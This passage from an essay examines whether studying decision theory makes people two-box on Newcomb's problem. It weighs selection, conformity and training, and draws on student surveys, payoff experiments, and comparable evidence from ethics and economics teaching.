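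Traits other than training in decision theory may matter more. *Great Minds do not Think Alike* (2023) reports that reflective thinking, education and personality predict some of philosophers' views. For example, less reflective thinking was associated with belief in God, and more reflective thinking with the view that science reveals the fundamental nature of the world. If people who habitually distrust their first answer are drawn to formal subjects, and if most people's first answer is to take one box, decision theory would attract two-boxers even if the training changed no one's mind, but both conditions are guesses.

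Egan, however, recalls that arguments converted many philosophers, including Egan, to causal decision theory. This is direct testimony of a training effect and deserves weight. It can't show how common conversion is, because nobody has collected the recollections of people who met the same arguments and were unmoved.

Conformity is a more plausible explanation for specialists than for philosophers in general. On average, philosophers correctly guessed that two-boxers led by 60 to 40 among their colleagues, and a lead of that size hardly makes one-boxing embarrassing. Among decision theorists, two-boxers outnumber one-boxers by more than three to one. Bourget and Chalmers observe that philosophers can use a view with the status of received wisdom as a premise, whereas those who reject it have to justify doing so. If causal decision theory has that status among specialists, a one-boxer may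 have to defend in every paper something that a two-boxer can assume. This would lead some one-boxers to change their view and others to move to a different subject.

### Students followed through a philosophy degree

Separating these explanations requires questioning the same people repeatedly, starting before they have learned much. Researchers did this with 226 undergraduates at the University of Warsaw, in two cohorts that began in 2017 and 2018. One group studied philosophy, and the comparison group studied cognitive science, which involves some philosophy, but less. The students answered the same questions at the start of each of six semesters and once more after the degree was due to end.

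The questions covered ten well-known thought experiments, but not Newcomb's problem. The researchers scored each response from −5 to +5, with the sign showing which answer the student gave and the size showing how confident the student was.

The clearest changes came in epistemology, the study of knowledge. In a Gettier case, someone has good reasons for a belief that turns out to be true only by luck. In the Fake Barns case, a driver looks at a real barn without realizing that the area is full of barn facades. Most epistemologists say the person in a Gettier case lacks knowledge, and the standard textbook answer is that the driver does too. First-semester classes covered both cases thoroughly. By the start of the second semester, the philosophy students' scores had moved towards the textbook answer by 2.3 points more than the comparison group's for the Gettier case and 1.9 points more for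 Fake Barns. In the barn case, the typical philosophy student went from saying the driver has knowledge to saying the driver doesn't.

The teaching seemed to have little effect on cases that the classes didn't cover. In the Truetemp case, a man has a device in his head that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature, though he has no idea why he has them. It too concerns the nature of knowledge, but the philosophy students' answers moved only slightly during the same semester. (The comparison is less tidy than it sounds, because the cognitive science students moved about 1.7 points in the opposite direction, for no obvious reason. Measured against them, the philosophy students' shift was as large as it was for the Gettier case.)

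The researchers concluded that the students had probably learned the accepted answers to particular cases and adopted them without much deliberation, rather than acquiring a general skill at judging thought experiments.

Philosophy students already differed from cognitive science students at the first session on two of the ten cases, Fake Barns and one about whether a side effect is intentional, so there was some selection. To test whether dissenters drop out, the researchers compared the first answers of students who were still responding at the third session with those of students who weren't, and found no significant differences. This is mild evidence that dissenters don't leave, but with groups this small, the test could have missed a moderate tendency. Students can also stop answering questionnaires without leaving philosophy.

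If Newcomb's problem works like the Gettier case, we should expect students' answers to change suddenly in the weeks when a class discusses it, and little before or after. We should also expect students to change their answer about the boxes but not their answers to other problems with the same structure, such as the prisoner's dilemma with a psychological twin, because they would have learned a verdict instead of a decision rule.

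But Newcomb's problem has no textbook answer as secure as the one about Gettier cases. Titelbaum's chapter sets out both sides and leaves a central objection unresolved. A better comparison may be Judith Jarvis Thomson's violinist case, in which you wake up connected to a sick musician who will die if you leave. Thomson used it to argue that you have no duty to stay. The Warsaw philosophy students moved away from her answer during the year they took ethics, but had moved back by the next session. Teaching a disputed case may change students' answers only temporarily. These findings all concern undergraduates, however, whereas decision theorists spend years on the subject.

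Other research confirms that both selection and training matter. *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies* (2023) compared students in a moral philosophy course with students in other courses and found that the philosophy course changed moral views. *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* uses records of more than half a million American undergraduates. It accounts for the abilities and dispositions of the students who choose philosophy, and still finds evidence that studying it improves reasoning. Better reasoning wouldn't settle which answer to Newcomb's problem students should move toward, since able reasoners defend both.

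### Readers who learned the case for one box

Readers of the forum Less Wrong come closest to having had the opposite education. They mostly met Newcomb's problem through arguments for one-boxing, many of them by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the forum's 2012 survey, 726 people chose one box and 78 chose two, so just under 10% of those who chose were two-boxers. Another 53 were unsure, 86 said they didn't understand the problem and 240 gave no answer.

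Less Wrong readers' preference for one box is hard to reconcile with the view that people choose two boxes once they understand the case. These readers had discussed the problem at length, and relatively few said that they didn't understand it. Either the arguments people hear affect their answers, or communities attract people who already agree with them, or both. The same explanations could apply to decision theorists' preference for two boxes.

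But the excess of one-boxers on the forum is smaller than it looks, because people without training in decision theory usually lean towards one box too. About two-thirds of Veritasium's audience chose one box, and that audience may resemble Less Wrong's more closely than a philosophy department does. The forum's readers were about 23 percentage points more likely than Veritasium's audience to choose one box. In 2020, decision theorists were less likely than other philosophers to choose one box, by almost the same margin.

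Shulman, who would take one box, considered several explanations for the forum's answers. One is that its readers allow for uncertainty about which decision theory is right. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing is better by $979,000 according to evidential decision theory, and two-boxing is better by $1,000 according to causal decision theory. Someone who weighed the two theories by how likely they thought each was to be correct would take one box if they gave the evidential theory a chance of more than 1 in 980. (This assumes that we can add up dollars across the two theories, which some philosophers dispute.)

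Shulman polled readers as what he called a weak test of this idea. A majority said they were at least 99% confident in one-boxing, and 77% were at least 80% confident. Such high confidence seems to count against hedging but doesn't exclude it, because a person who was unsure about the theories could still be very sure that one-boxing was the sensible bet.

Another explanation is that the readers knew relevant work in computer science that philosophers didn't. Some of it concerns programs that read each other's code before playing the prisoner's dilemma. A program can do well in this game by cooperating with suitable partners. Shulman guessed that new graduate students who read this literature would shift towards one-boxing, but he doubted that it would move a group from preferring two boxes by almost three to one to preferring one box by nine to one. At least one reader reported coming round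 to one-boxing after thinking about artificial intelligences that could simulate a person accurately.

Shulman's remaining explanation is that the forum's readers had less philosophical training on average than professional philosophers, and that almost every post on decision theory there had argued for one-boxing or taken it for granted. He thought opinion might shift towards two-boxing if academic decision theorists argued their case on the forum, or if there was less social pressure to one-box. This seems the strongest of his explanations, because it relies only on the ordinary effects of hearing one side. It also applies to students whose teachers and textbooks all favor causal decision theory.

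Readers' replies added selection to the list of possible explanations. One reader had not learned of the problem from Yudkowsky but still thought one-boxing was obvious, and suspected that people who stayed on the forum were those who found its way of thinking intuitive. Another thought that the forum's readers took the problem to be about how to win, while most people took it to be about which choice was more logical in the abstract. If so, the forum's readers disagree with philosophers partly because they are answering a different question. The same reader suggested checking by putting the problem to people who resemble the forum's readers but have never read about it there. Shulman's figures include no such group, so we can't use them to separate the forum's influence from the views and inclinations its readers already had.

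### A study that could separate the explanations

None of this research tested people on Newcomb's problem before and after a course in decision theory, and no published study appears to have done so. Such a study would not be hard to run. A university could hold a lottery among students who want the course to decide who takes it this semester and who takes it next. Because the lottery assigns the groups, any difference in their answers at the end of the first semester, beyond what chance would produce, would be an effect of training. Comparing both groups' answers at the start with those of students who had no interest in the course would measure selection.

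The smaller the effect, the more students such a study would need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the two-box share from 47% to 60%, it would need about 230 students in each group who choose either one box or two. Detecting a rise to 70% would require only about 70 in each. Several universities together could recruit the larger number within a few years.

Unlike the PhilPapers survey, the questionnaire would have to describe the problem in full so that students who had never heard of it could answer. It should ask students how much money they would get for each combination of choice and prediction, to see whether those who switch had misunderstood the problem at first. It should also include problems with the same structure that the course doesn't cover, to show whether students have learned a decision rule or only an answer to Newcomb's problem.

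To test separately for conformity, the researchers could tell a randomly chosen part of the waiting group, before the course begins, how decision theorists voted, without giving any arguments. If that alone moved students towards taking both boxes, some of the course's apparent effect would probably be deference. Students should also answer anonymously, so that they have no reason to please the instructor, and the researchers should keep questioning those who drop the course. Questioning students again a year later would show whether any change had lasted longer than the change in views about Thomson's violinist.

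To learn whether people with certain views become decision theorists, researchers would need to question people as they entered graduate school and again ten or fifteen years later, because a single course can't show who goes on to join the field. Fewer than 3% of the philosophers who completed the 2020 survey were decision theorists who gave a view on the problem. At that rate, a thousand entrants who all became professional philosophers would include fewer than thirty such specialists. Asking today's specialists what they first thought would be quicker, but people often remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. Departments could begin now by asking each year's new doctoral students about the problem and keeping their answers.

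## Whether a stated answer shows what a person would do

If departments kept their doctoral students' answers to Newcomb's problem, the records would show what the students said, but not necessarily what they would do. A student can call two-boxing rational and still take only the opaque box, giving up the $1,000, when a million may be at stake. A course in decision theory could therefore change many students' answers without changing what any of them would do.

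### Four things one answer could mean

When someone answers "two boxes", we might take it as evidence of any of these:

- a judgment that taking both boxes is the rational choice
- a forecast that they would take both if the situation arose
- the choice they would make on a given day with real money in the boxes
- the disposition that a predictor tries to detect, meaning what they would generally do if they faced the boxes

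A person's answer to Newcomb's problem can express a judgment about which choice is rational or a prediction of what they would do, and polls often leave respondents to decide which to give. An experiment with real payments records an actual choice, which is good evidence of what a person is disposed to do, although people sometimes act out of character.

These four need not agree in one person. Imagine a lecturer who teaches that two-boxing is rational and says so in surveys. She expects that with a million dollars at stake she would lose her nerve and take one box. On the day, annoyed by the predictor's confidence, she takes both. The predictor had expected her to take one, as she would have on almost any other day, so she leaves with $1,001,000.

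The essay *Newcomb's problem as an epistemic Rorschach test* describes how its author, who trained as a natural scientist, first met the puzzle in Veritasium's video. The author chose one box because the predictor's record was so impressive, but couldn't shake off a "gnawing feeling" that this was irrational. Such a person might answer "two boxes" if asked what is rational and "one box" if asked what they would do.

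Naito and Shirado fitted a model to their participants' decisions that allows for a gap between the action a person anticipates and the one they choose. In the model, p is the probability a participant assigns to the AI having predicted the action they anticipate taking, and q is how far they expect to act as anticipated. If q is 1, taking one box is a sign that the AI predicted one-boxing. If q is 0, the final act gives no evidence about the prediction, and two-boxing is worth $1 more whatever p is. People who think they can plan to take one box and then take both are treating q as 0. That plan shouldn't work in Neal's version of the problem, where the predictor forecasts the final choice, including any change of mind after it has filled the boxes.

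### Doubt about which theory is right

People can also have a good reason to act against their own judgment of what is rational, namely that the judgment might be mistaken. Take someone who finds causal decision theory more convincing but gives the evidential theory some probability, e, of being right. Weighting each theory's advantage by its probability gives the cutoff of 1 in 980 that applies to a 99% accurate predictor. One-boxing comes out ahead when

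979,000 × e > 1,000 × (1 − e), that is, when e > 1,000 ÷ 980,000 ≈ 0.00102.

A philosopher who is 99% sure of causal decision theory would gain 0.01 × $979,000 − 0.99 × $1,000 = $8,800 on average by one-boxing, according to this calculation. That philosopher could sincerely say both that two-boxing is probably the rational choice and that they would take one box.

The result depends heavily on the prizes. If the visible box holds S, the opaque box holds L when full, and the predictor's accuracy is R for both choices, the evidential advantage of one-boxing is (2R − 1) × L − S. The causal advantage of two-boxing is S. The two balance when

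e = S ÷ ((2R − 1) × L).

With $1,000 in the visible box and a 99% accurate predictor, the thresholds are:

| Prize in the opaque box | Credence in the evidential theory above which one-boxing wins |
|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| $100,000 | 1% |
| $10,000 | 10% |
| $2,000 | 51% |
| $1,500 | 68% |

In *Normative uncertainty in Newcomb's problem*, Carl Shulman distinguished between what a person thinks the best theory recommends and what they would do given their doubts. The usual payoff ratio of 1,000 to 1 is arbitrary, and most theories that favor one box do so at far lower ratios. Someone who gives those theories a 1 in 10 chance of being right might take one box at 1,000 to 1 but both boxes at 2 to 1. Shulman applied the point to the decision theorists in the 2009 PhilPapers survey, who favored two boxes by 19 to 8. If they were reporting which theory they thought correct, their majority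 was clear but far too small to justify 1,000-to-1 confidence in two-boxing.

A commenter on Shulman's post raised the opposite possibility, that two-boxers have already allowed for their doubts. If so, they must be more than 99.8% sure that the evidential theory is wrong, because with the usual prizes, anyone less sure who hedged would take only one box.

Hedging could also hide a training effect. Suppose a course raises a student's confidence in causal decision theory from 40% to 99%, with the rest going to evidential decision theory. The student's judgment switches from one box to two. But if the student hedges, they would take one box both before and after the course, because the opaque box might hold $1 million. If the opaque prize were $2,000, the same change in confidence would also change the choice.

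### Whether the stakes can be compared

The calculation adds dollars across two theories, and a critic can deny that the theories share a scale. The same problem arises in ethics, where someone may be torn between a theory that requires killing one person to save five and a theory that forbids it. Neither theory provides a way to compare its stakes with the other's. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* discusses averaging across moral theories in this way and concedes that the average is undefined unless we can compare the theories quantitatively.

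The philosopher William MacAskill (2013) replied in *Meta Decision Theory and Newcomb's Problem* that comparisons between the causal and evidential theories are easy. According to *The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, this is because the theories disagree about which probabilities to use but don't specify how much to value an outcome. One can therefore multiply either theory's probabilities by the same values, whether dollars or lives saved.

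Some decision theorists prefer to derive a person's values from their preferences instead of taking the values as given. For these theorists, MacAskill and colleagues propose a common scale for evidential and causal decision theory, based on a theorem of Joyce's that covers both. They set the scale using preferences that assume only what is certain to be true, because the two theories can't disagree about those.

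A common scale does not always favor one-boxing, because it can make the causal stakes larger than the evidential ones. MacAskill and colleagues describe a player who has one box holding $10,000 for a good charity and another that may hold $20,000 for it. The player's evil twin faces the same problem with half the money, and every dollar the twin wins for an "anti-charity" cancels out a dollar of the player's. If the twins always choose alike, the twin's winnings halve the evidential advantage of one-boxing, from $9,600 to $4,800, while the causal advantage of two-boxing remains $10,000.

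Correlated choices can also have the opposite effect. In another of their cases, the visible box holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and the opaque box holds ten doses or none. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing is better by 8.8 lives on the evidential calculation, and two-boxing is better by one life on the causal calculation, so the threshold for e is about 10%. If a hundred people facing this choice are certain to make the same choice, the evidential advantage rises to 880 lives while the causal advantage is still one. The threshold then falls to about 0.1%, but only for someone who cares about the people the others would save.

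The shared scale seems reasonable when the prizes are sums of money. A causal decision theorist may object that the $979,000 only measures how good the news would be. But anyone who hedges gives some weight to a figure they think is probably the wrong one to use.

Whether people should hedge at all is a harder question. MacAskill and colleagues argue that they should, using a version of Newcomb's problem in which the visible box is empty. Taking both boxes then has no causal advantage, while evidential decision theory favors one-boxing by $980,000, so taking one box seems the better choice even for someone 90% sure of causal decision theory. In another example, someone can pay $5 for a book from the future that proves which decision theory is correct. Neither theory can justify the expense, because each already recommends a choice, but refusing to pay looks reckless when lives depend on that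 choice.

But people can also doubt the rule for hedging, and any rule for handling that doubt, which could lead to an infinite regress. One rival rule is to act on whichever theory seems most likely. MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether people ought to hedge. Taking such doubts into account does not automatically favor the evidential theory, since MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, used the same general approach to argue for the causal theory.

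People may hedge between the two theories, whether or not they should. MacAskill and colleagues report a study, run with coauthors, in which participants were more likely to take one box when the evidential theory had more at stake than the causal theory. But doubt about the story would have a similar effect. With the usual prizes, a one in a thousand chance that the choice affects the opaque box is also enough to justify one-boxing, and, as with hedging, the chance needed rises as the opaque prize shrinks.

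This difficulty arises in a case from MacAskill's 2013 post. The visible box can save a million children. If the predictor foresaw one-boxing, the opaque box can save another million and also holds a stick of gum. MacAskill thinks that people should clearly take both boxes, and that uncertainty about decision theory best explains why. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that ordinary doubt about the predictor's perfection is enough to explain it, and the arithmetic supports him. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxing saves 990,000 children on average and two-boxing saves 1,010,000, so even evidential decision theory recommends taking both.

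### Binding oneself before the prediction

Many causal decision theorists would commit to one-boxing before the prediction is made but defend two-boxing afterward, because only the earlier commitment can affect the prediction.

A contract that fines the signer $2,000 for taking both boxes would lead them to take one box even by causal reasoning, because the fine outweighs the extra $1,000. If the predictor is 99% accurate and can take the contract into account, signing before the prediction causes it to expect one-boxing and fill the opaque box. The signer wins $990,000 on average, compared with $11,000 for someone who doesn't sign and takes both boxes, so causal decision theory values signing at $979,000. Once the predictor has filled the opaque box or left it empty, causal decision theory recommends refusing to sign, because signing can no longer affect what the box contains and would only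 cost the player $1,000.

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* recounts an imagined dialogue by Joyce. In it, a causal decision theorist admits that it would have been better to be the one-boxing type, but denies that this is a reason to take one box when facing the choice.

Resolving to one-box may not be enough to make someone do it. A causal decision theorist who reconsiders in the room will see that taking both boxes gains $1,000 and loses nothing, and a good predictor will have foreseen that. When a commenter on Shulman's post recommended precommitting to one box, another replied that people have only a limited ability to commit themselves. The predictor might also work from data collected before the player had thought about the problem. A commitment would then come too late to influence the prediction, so causal decision theory would give no reason to make one.

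A person can deliberately develop a disposition to act against their own judgment. A student who had learned causal decision theory thoroughly might answer "two boxes" in the exam and then look for a way to become a one-boxer.

A forecast of what a player will choose can also differ from what the player is disposed to choose. Neal allows the predictor to consider a player's grades in past courses. Those grades may be useful clues, but a predictor that relied on them could misjudge a student who did well in a course on causal decision theory without being persuaded by it.

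### Answers that cost nothing

An answer to a hypothetical question has no effect on what the respondent earns, so it can serve other purposes, such as showing loyalty to a side. Shulman asked Less Wrong readers for the lowest payoff ratio at which they would take one box, with the visible box fixed at $1,000. At least five readers chose 1 to 1. At that ratio, the opaque box holds at most $1,000, so one-boxing can never pay more than two-boxing, and it pays less if the predictor makes a mistake.

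Some of them may have meant any ratio above 1 to 1, or thought a simple rule would make them easier to predict. But one commenter saw value in "sticking one's neck out to prove a point". Another worried that one-boxing might have become an "applause light", the forum's term for a statement people make mainly to win approval.

Two-boxers may have similar motives. In the discussion under *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, one reader suggested that two-boxing appeals to people who see themselves as rational, because they can feel that the game is punishing them for it. Another thought that Asimov, who would have taken both boxes as a vote for free will, wasn't taking the stakes seriously enough, and proposed replacing the million dollars with a daughter's life. These are guesses about other people's motives, but they point to the same weakness in hypothetical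 polls, which is that respondents can vote for free will without giving up a million dollars.

Answers can also be unstable for simpler reasons. Another reader in that discussion said they would take one box when the opaque box might hold $1 million. When asked what they would do if the possible prize were $1,500 and the predictor were right 999 times out of 1,000, they first said they would switch to two boxes, then edited the comment to say they would still take one.

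It isn't clear whether real money would push people toward one-boxing or two-boxing. King's College London's *Do higher stakes make for better decisions?* describes experiments with more than 1,600 participants in two strategic games, where participants were less likely to choose dominated strategies when they stood to gain more. This finding may not carry over to a game with a predictor, even though two-boxing dominates one-boxing. In ordinary games a player's choice usually isn't evidence of what the opponent has done, so the evidential theory rejects dominated strategies as well.

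### Experiments with real payments or real predictions

Naito and Shirado's box game is the clearest example of a Newcomb experiment with real payments. After passing a test on the rules, participants could win up to $4 from the boxes, on top of $3 for about 15 minutes' work. Over 40% of those told of an AI's prediction took only Box B, although the prediction was fake. In the first study, the supposed AI always forecast one-boxing, so every one-boxer won $3 from the boxes and every two-boxer won $4. Compared with everyone taking both boxes, the amount of one-boxing seen across the first two studies would lower average earnings by 10.7% if the AI always forecast one box and by 42.9% if it always forecast two.

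These choices show that people will give up a guaranteed dollar because of a prediction they believe in, but not what they would do once they had good evidence that the predictor was accurate. The same participants didn't answer a hypothetical version first, so the results also can't show how often people do what they say they would.

In the second study, Naito and Shirado asked participants, after they had chosen, whether taking both boxes or only Box B was more rational, with "not sure" as a third option. Comparing each person's answer with their paid choice would directly measure the gap between judgment and choice, but might understate it because people tend to defend a choice they have just made.

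Tabatabaeian, Pilkington and Dale (2015), in *Real-world implementation of Newcomb's thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques*, recorded how participants moved a computer mouse while the task was being explained and while they decided. Using these movements, they correctly predicted 73% of decisions before participants made them. The consistency of the movements across the two phases was also related to how long people took to respond, which Tabatabaeian and colleagues interpret as a sign of indecision.

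The published abstract omits the payoffs, the number of participants, how many of them chose each option, and whether the predictions determined what was in the boxes. If 73% had chosen the same option, a predictor could have matched the reported accuracy by predicting that option for everyone.

Still, a predictor who correctly identified 73% of one-boxers and 73% of two-boxers would be accurate enough for a real Newcomb game with small prizes. With $1 in the visible box and $5 or nothing in the opaque one, one-boxing would be worth 0.73 × $5 = $3.65 on the evidential calculation, and two-boxing would be worth $1 + 0.27 × $5 = $2.35. The experimenters would pay each participant at most $6 in prizes.

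### How to tell whether a course changed the disposition

Such a game could be added to a study in which a lottery decides who takes a decision theory course first. All the students would play before the first group takes the course and again some weeks after that group finishes. They would also say which choice is rational and which they expect to make. The table shows how students who had taken the course should differ from those still waiting if the course pushed them towards two boxes.

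| What the course changed | Call two-boxing rational | Expect to take both | Take both when paid | Predictor forecasts two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the judgment | More often | No change | No change | No change |
| The judgment and the self-forecast | More often | More often | No change | No change |
| The disposition as well | More often | More often | More often | More often |

The predictor must not have access to data on who has taken the course, or it could forecast two-boxing from that alone. It should be trained on mouse movements from people outside the study. If its forecasts for trained students shift towards two boxes and remain accurate, the course has changed something that shows in behavior before the choice. If the choices change but the forecasts don't, the predictor may be failing to detect the relevant behavior, or students may be changing their minds after the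 prediction. The experiment would need about 210 students in each group to detect a rise in paid two-boxing from 57%, roughly the rate in Naito and Shirado's studies, to 70%.

Asking students for a single choice could miss a change in their views that is too small to alter that choice. *Newcomb's problem as an epistemic Rorschach test* suggests raising the visible sum until a person switches from one box to two. If the predictor is 73% accurate and the opaque box may hold $5, a strict evidentialist switches when the visible sum reaches 0.46 × $5 = $2.30. A strict causalist takes both boxes even when the visible sum is one cent. Someone who hedges between the two theories, giving the evidential one probability e, switches at e × $2.30. If a course lowered a student's switching point from $2.00 to $1.20, a single question with a visible sum of $1 would miss the effect, because the student would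 still take one box. To encourage honest answers, the experimenters could secretly draw one visible sum in advance, fill the opaque box according to the forecast for that sum, and pay each student according to their choice at that sum.

Offering students a binding contract would help show whether they had learned causal decision theory or only its best-known answer. In the $1 and $5 game, a causal decision theorist should pay up to $1.30 before the prediction to be bound to one box, if the predictor can detect the commitment as well as it detects unforced choices. After the prediction, they should pay nothing for the contract and take both boxes if still free to do so. Students who had only learned to say "two boxes", but would actually take one, would gain nothing from the contract at either time. The experimenters should offer it to a random subset of the students, because the offer itself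 might teach them something about the problem.

Students might also take both boxes out of loyalty to what they had learned, since consistency would cost them only a few dollars. The experimenters could check for this by multiplying both prizes by 100 for a few randomly chosen students and telling them before they choose. Neither hedging nor doubt about the causal story should change the choice at $100 and $500, because the thresholds for both depend only on the ratio between the prizes. If trained students took both boxes in the small game but went back to one box in the large one, the course had probably taught them an answer that they would stick to only when little money was at stake.

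## Whether teaching changes conduct in ethics and economics

Nobody has run such an experiment, so the nearest evidence comes from ethics and economics. Both subjects, like decision theory, teach rules of choice. Their students regularly follow or ignore those rules when they decide what to eat, give away or keep, so researchers have measured their conduct as well as their opinions.

### How ethics professors behave

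Ethics professors have spent longer than almost anyone studying how people should act. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) lists 18 measures of whether ethicists behave differently from other professors, such as how often they answer students' emails, vote, or leave trash in conference rooms. Fifteen of the 18 showed no statistically significant difference. Across the 17 measures Schwitzgebel and Rust could combine, ethicists broke the relevant norm 30.1% of the time and other philosophers 31.0%.

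Ethicists hold stricter views about eating meat than other professors do. *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) reports a survey of 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. In the survey, 60% of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% and 45% of the other two groups. Ethicists were somewhat more likely to report never eating it, but they differed from professors outside philosophy by 41 points in opinion and only 8 points in what they said they ate at that meal.

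These comparisons can't show how studying ethics affected the professors' conduct, because nobody measured that conduct before they studied it. They do show that a profession can differ greatly from similar professions in its judgments but only a little in its conduct. The same could be true of decision theorists, but the parallel is imperfect. An ethicist who thinks that eating meat is wrong may still want a steak. A decision theorist who wants the money and thinks that taking both boxes pays more has no such competing desire, and would need some other reason to take one box, such as doubt about the theory.

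### Students after a class on eating meat

Until recently, there was little evidence on students. *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, 2013) found two laboratory studies of honesty and two sets of data on donations. Together, these suggested that ethics teaching had no overall effect on conduct.

*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports a controlled study of 1,332 students in four philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. About half the students read an article by the philosopher James Rachels against eating factory-farmed meat and discussed it for 50 minutes. The others read and discussed an article by Singer on giving to charity. Each group could also watch an optional video on its topic. Cokelet and Singer expected the first group to buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable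 change.

About a week later, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers also obtained campus dining receipts for 495 of the students. They focused on purchases of at least $4.99 to exclude most snacks. The share of these purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. Hardly anyone seems to have become a vegetarian. Many students bought somewhat less meat, and the effect appeared to last at least several weeks.

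Students' opinions only weakly predicted their purchases. The correlation between thinking meat unethical and buying it was −0.13, so differences in opinion accounted for less than 2% of the variation in purchases. The class may therefore have changed some students' opinions and other students' purchases. The researchers also gave students a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant and found no effect on what they chose. Only a third redeemed it, and of those, 10% in each group chose something without meat or fish. The lesson on charity may have backfired, since students who had read Singer's case against luxuries were less likely than the meat group to say they planned to avoid spending on them.

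All the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians, and many students had watched at least part of a video with factory-farm footage, so the arguments may not have caused the change. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) reports a follow-up with 730 students, which used teaching assistants with a range of diets and showed the video to only half of the discussion groups. The researchers had receipts for 113 of the 730 students and for 226 others who had not taken the classes.

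| Group | Call eating factory-farmed meat unethical, before and after | Purchases of $4.99 or more with meat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Article, discussion and film | 35%, 51% | 51%, 37% |
| Article and discussion only | 37%, 56% | 50%, 47% |
| Not in the classes | not asked | 52%, 53% |

The film made no detectable difference to opinions, but meat purchases fell much further among students who had seen it. Among those who hadn't, the fall in meat among larger purchases could have been chance, although the share of all purchases containing meat fell from 30% to 25%. Each of the two taught groups had fewer than 60 students, so this is only suggestive. It fits the idea that an argument alone can change what people say more than what they do, and that pictures of suffering animals have an additional effect. A course in decision theory has no obvious counterpart to the film.

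Other attempts to change what people eat have had mixed results. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a study of 215 economics students at Occidental College, some of whom heard a talk on how meat affects the climate and health. Among those who heard it, the share of meals with meat fell from about 58% to 54% straight afterward. In *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption*, which reports two voucher experiments, 72.7% of people who had watched an environmental video used a café voucher for a meat-free meal, compared with 29.4% of a control group. But *Changing Hearts and Plates* (Haile, Jalil and colleagues, 2021) tracked about 200,000 campus meals and found that animal-welfare pamphlets had no significant long-term effect overall. *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) tested a 20-minute film in three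 randomized experiments. The film greatly changed what viewers intended to eat but had no detectable effect on what they ate.

### Whether expertise steadies a verdict

Training might make people's verdicts firmer even if it doesn't change their conduct. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Professional Philosophers' Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects* tested this with 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one problem, a disaster threatens several hundred people, and participants choose between saving some of them for certain and taking a gamble that saves the same number on average. When the options described how many people would die, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 32% when the same options described how many would be saved. The wording moved the other participants slightly less, from 83% to 43%.

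The order of the questions also affected the answers. Participants judged two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar: diverting it towards a single victim, and pushing or dropping someone into its path. Among professors who specialized in ethics, 26% rated the two acts as morally equivalent when they read the diversion case first, compared with 56% when they read it second. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these very problems, or said they already had stable opinions about them, were no less affected by the order than the rest. Making people wait and reflect before answering did not reduce the effect either.

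Answers can also depend on whether a story is about the reader or someone else. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, used a story in which a traveler can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. Among 62 philosophers, 36% of those who read the version about "you" thought that shooting was obligatory, compared with 9% of those who read the version about "Jim". Among 40 undergraduates the difference was reversed, with 19% for "you" and 53% for "Jim". Training seems to have been associated with a different bias here rather than less bias.

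None of these experiments used Newcomb's problem, where order may affect specialists less. But they suggest that the order in which a course presents its cases could matter. Students who read the appletini case before Newcomb's problem, as in Titelbaum's chapter, may give the causal answer to both because of the order rather than because the argument persuades them. A teacher could test this by giving half the class Newcomb's problem first.

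### Economics students in the prisoner's dilemma

Economics courses teach dominance reasoning directly, often using the prisoner's dilemma. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, had students play the game for real money. The payoffs were the same as in Arbital's version, so defecting always paid a player $1 more than cooperating. Students met in groups of three, talked, and then chose privately how to play against each of the other two. The payments included a random amount so that nobody could work out what a partner had done.

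Across 267 games, economics majors defected 60.4% of the time and other students 38.8%. Men defected more than women, and economics majors are more often men, but a gap of about 17 points remained after Frank and colleagues controlled for sex, year of study and the version of the game. In the versions that didn't allow promises, economics majors defected 71.8% of the time and other students 47.3%.

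When players could promise to cooperate, the gap almost disappeared, with 28.6% of economics majors and 25.9% of the others defecting. Nobody could enforce the promises or find out who had broken one, so the dominance argument for defecting was as strong as before. The economics majors had presumably learned that argument, but most of them didn't act on it after promising to cooperate.

### The prisoner's dilemma as a Newcomb problem

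David Lewis argued in a 1979 paper, "Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem", that the two puzzles are the same. Any process can replace the predictor in Newcomb's problem if it decides whether the player gets the large prize, is a good guide to what the player chooses, and isn't affected by that choice. A partner who thinks very much as the player does can fill this role, since the partner's decision is good evidence of the player's own. The partner can decide before, during or after the player's choice.

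The game that Frank and colleagues used fits this description exactly. Cooperating amounts to sending the partner $2, and defecting to keeping $1 for oneself:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | $2 | $0 |
| Player defects | $3 | $1 |

The player's own dollar is the visible box, and the partner's $2 is the opaque box. The opaque box is full only if the partner cooperates, so defecting corresponds to two-boxing. Lewis, a two-boxer, therefore accepted that defecting is rational however alike the two players are. If students learn this reasoning and act on it, teaching causal decision theory could make them less cooperative with people like themselves.

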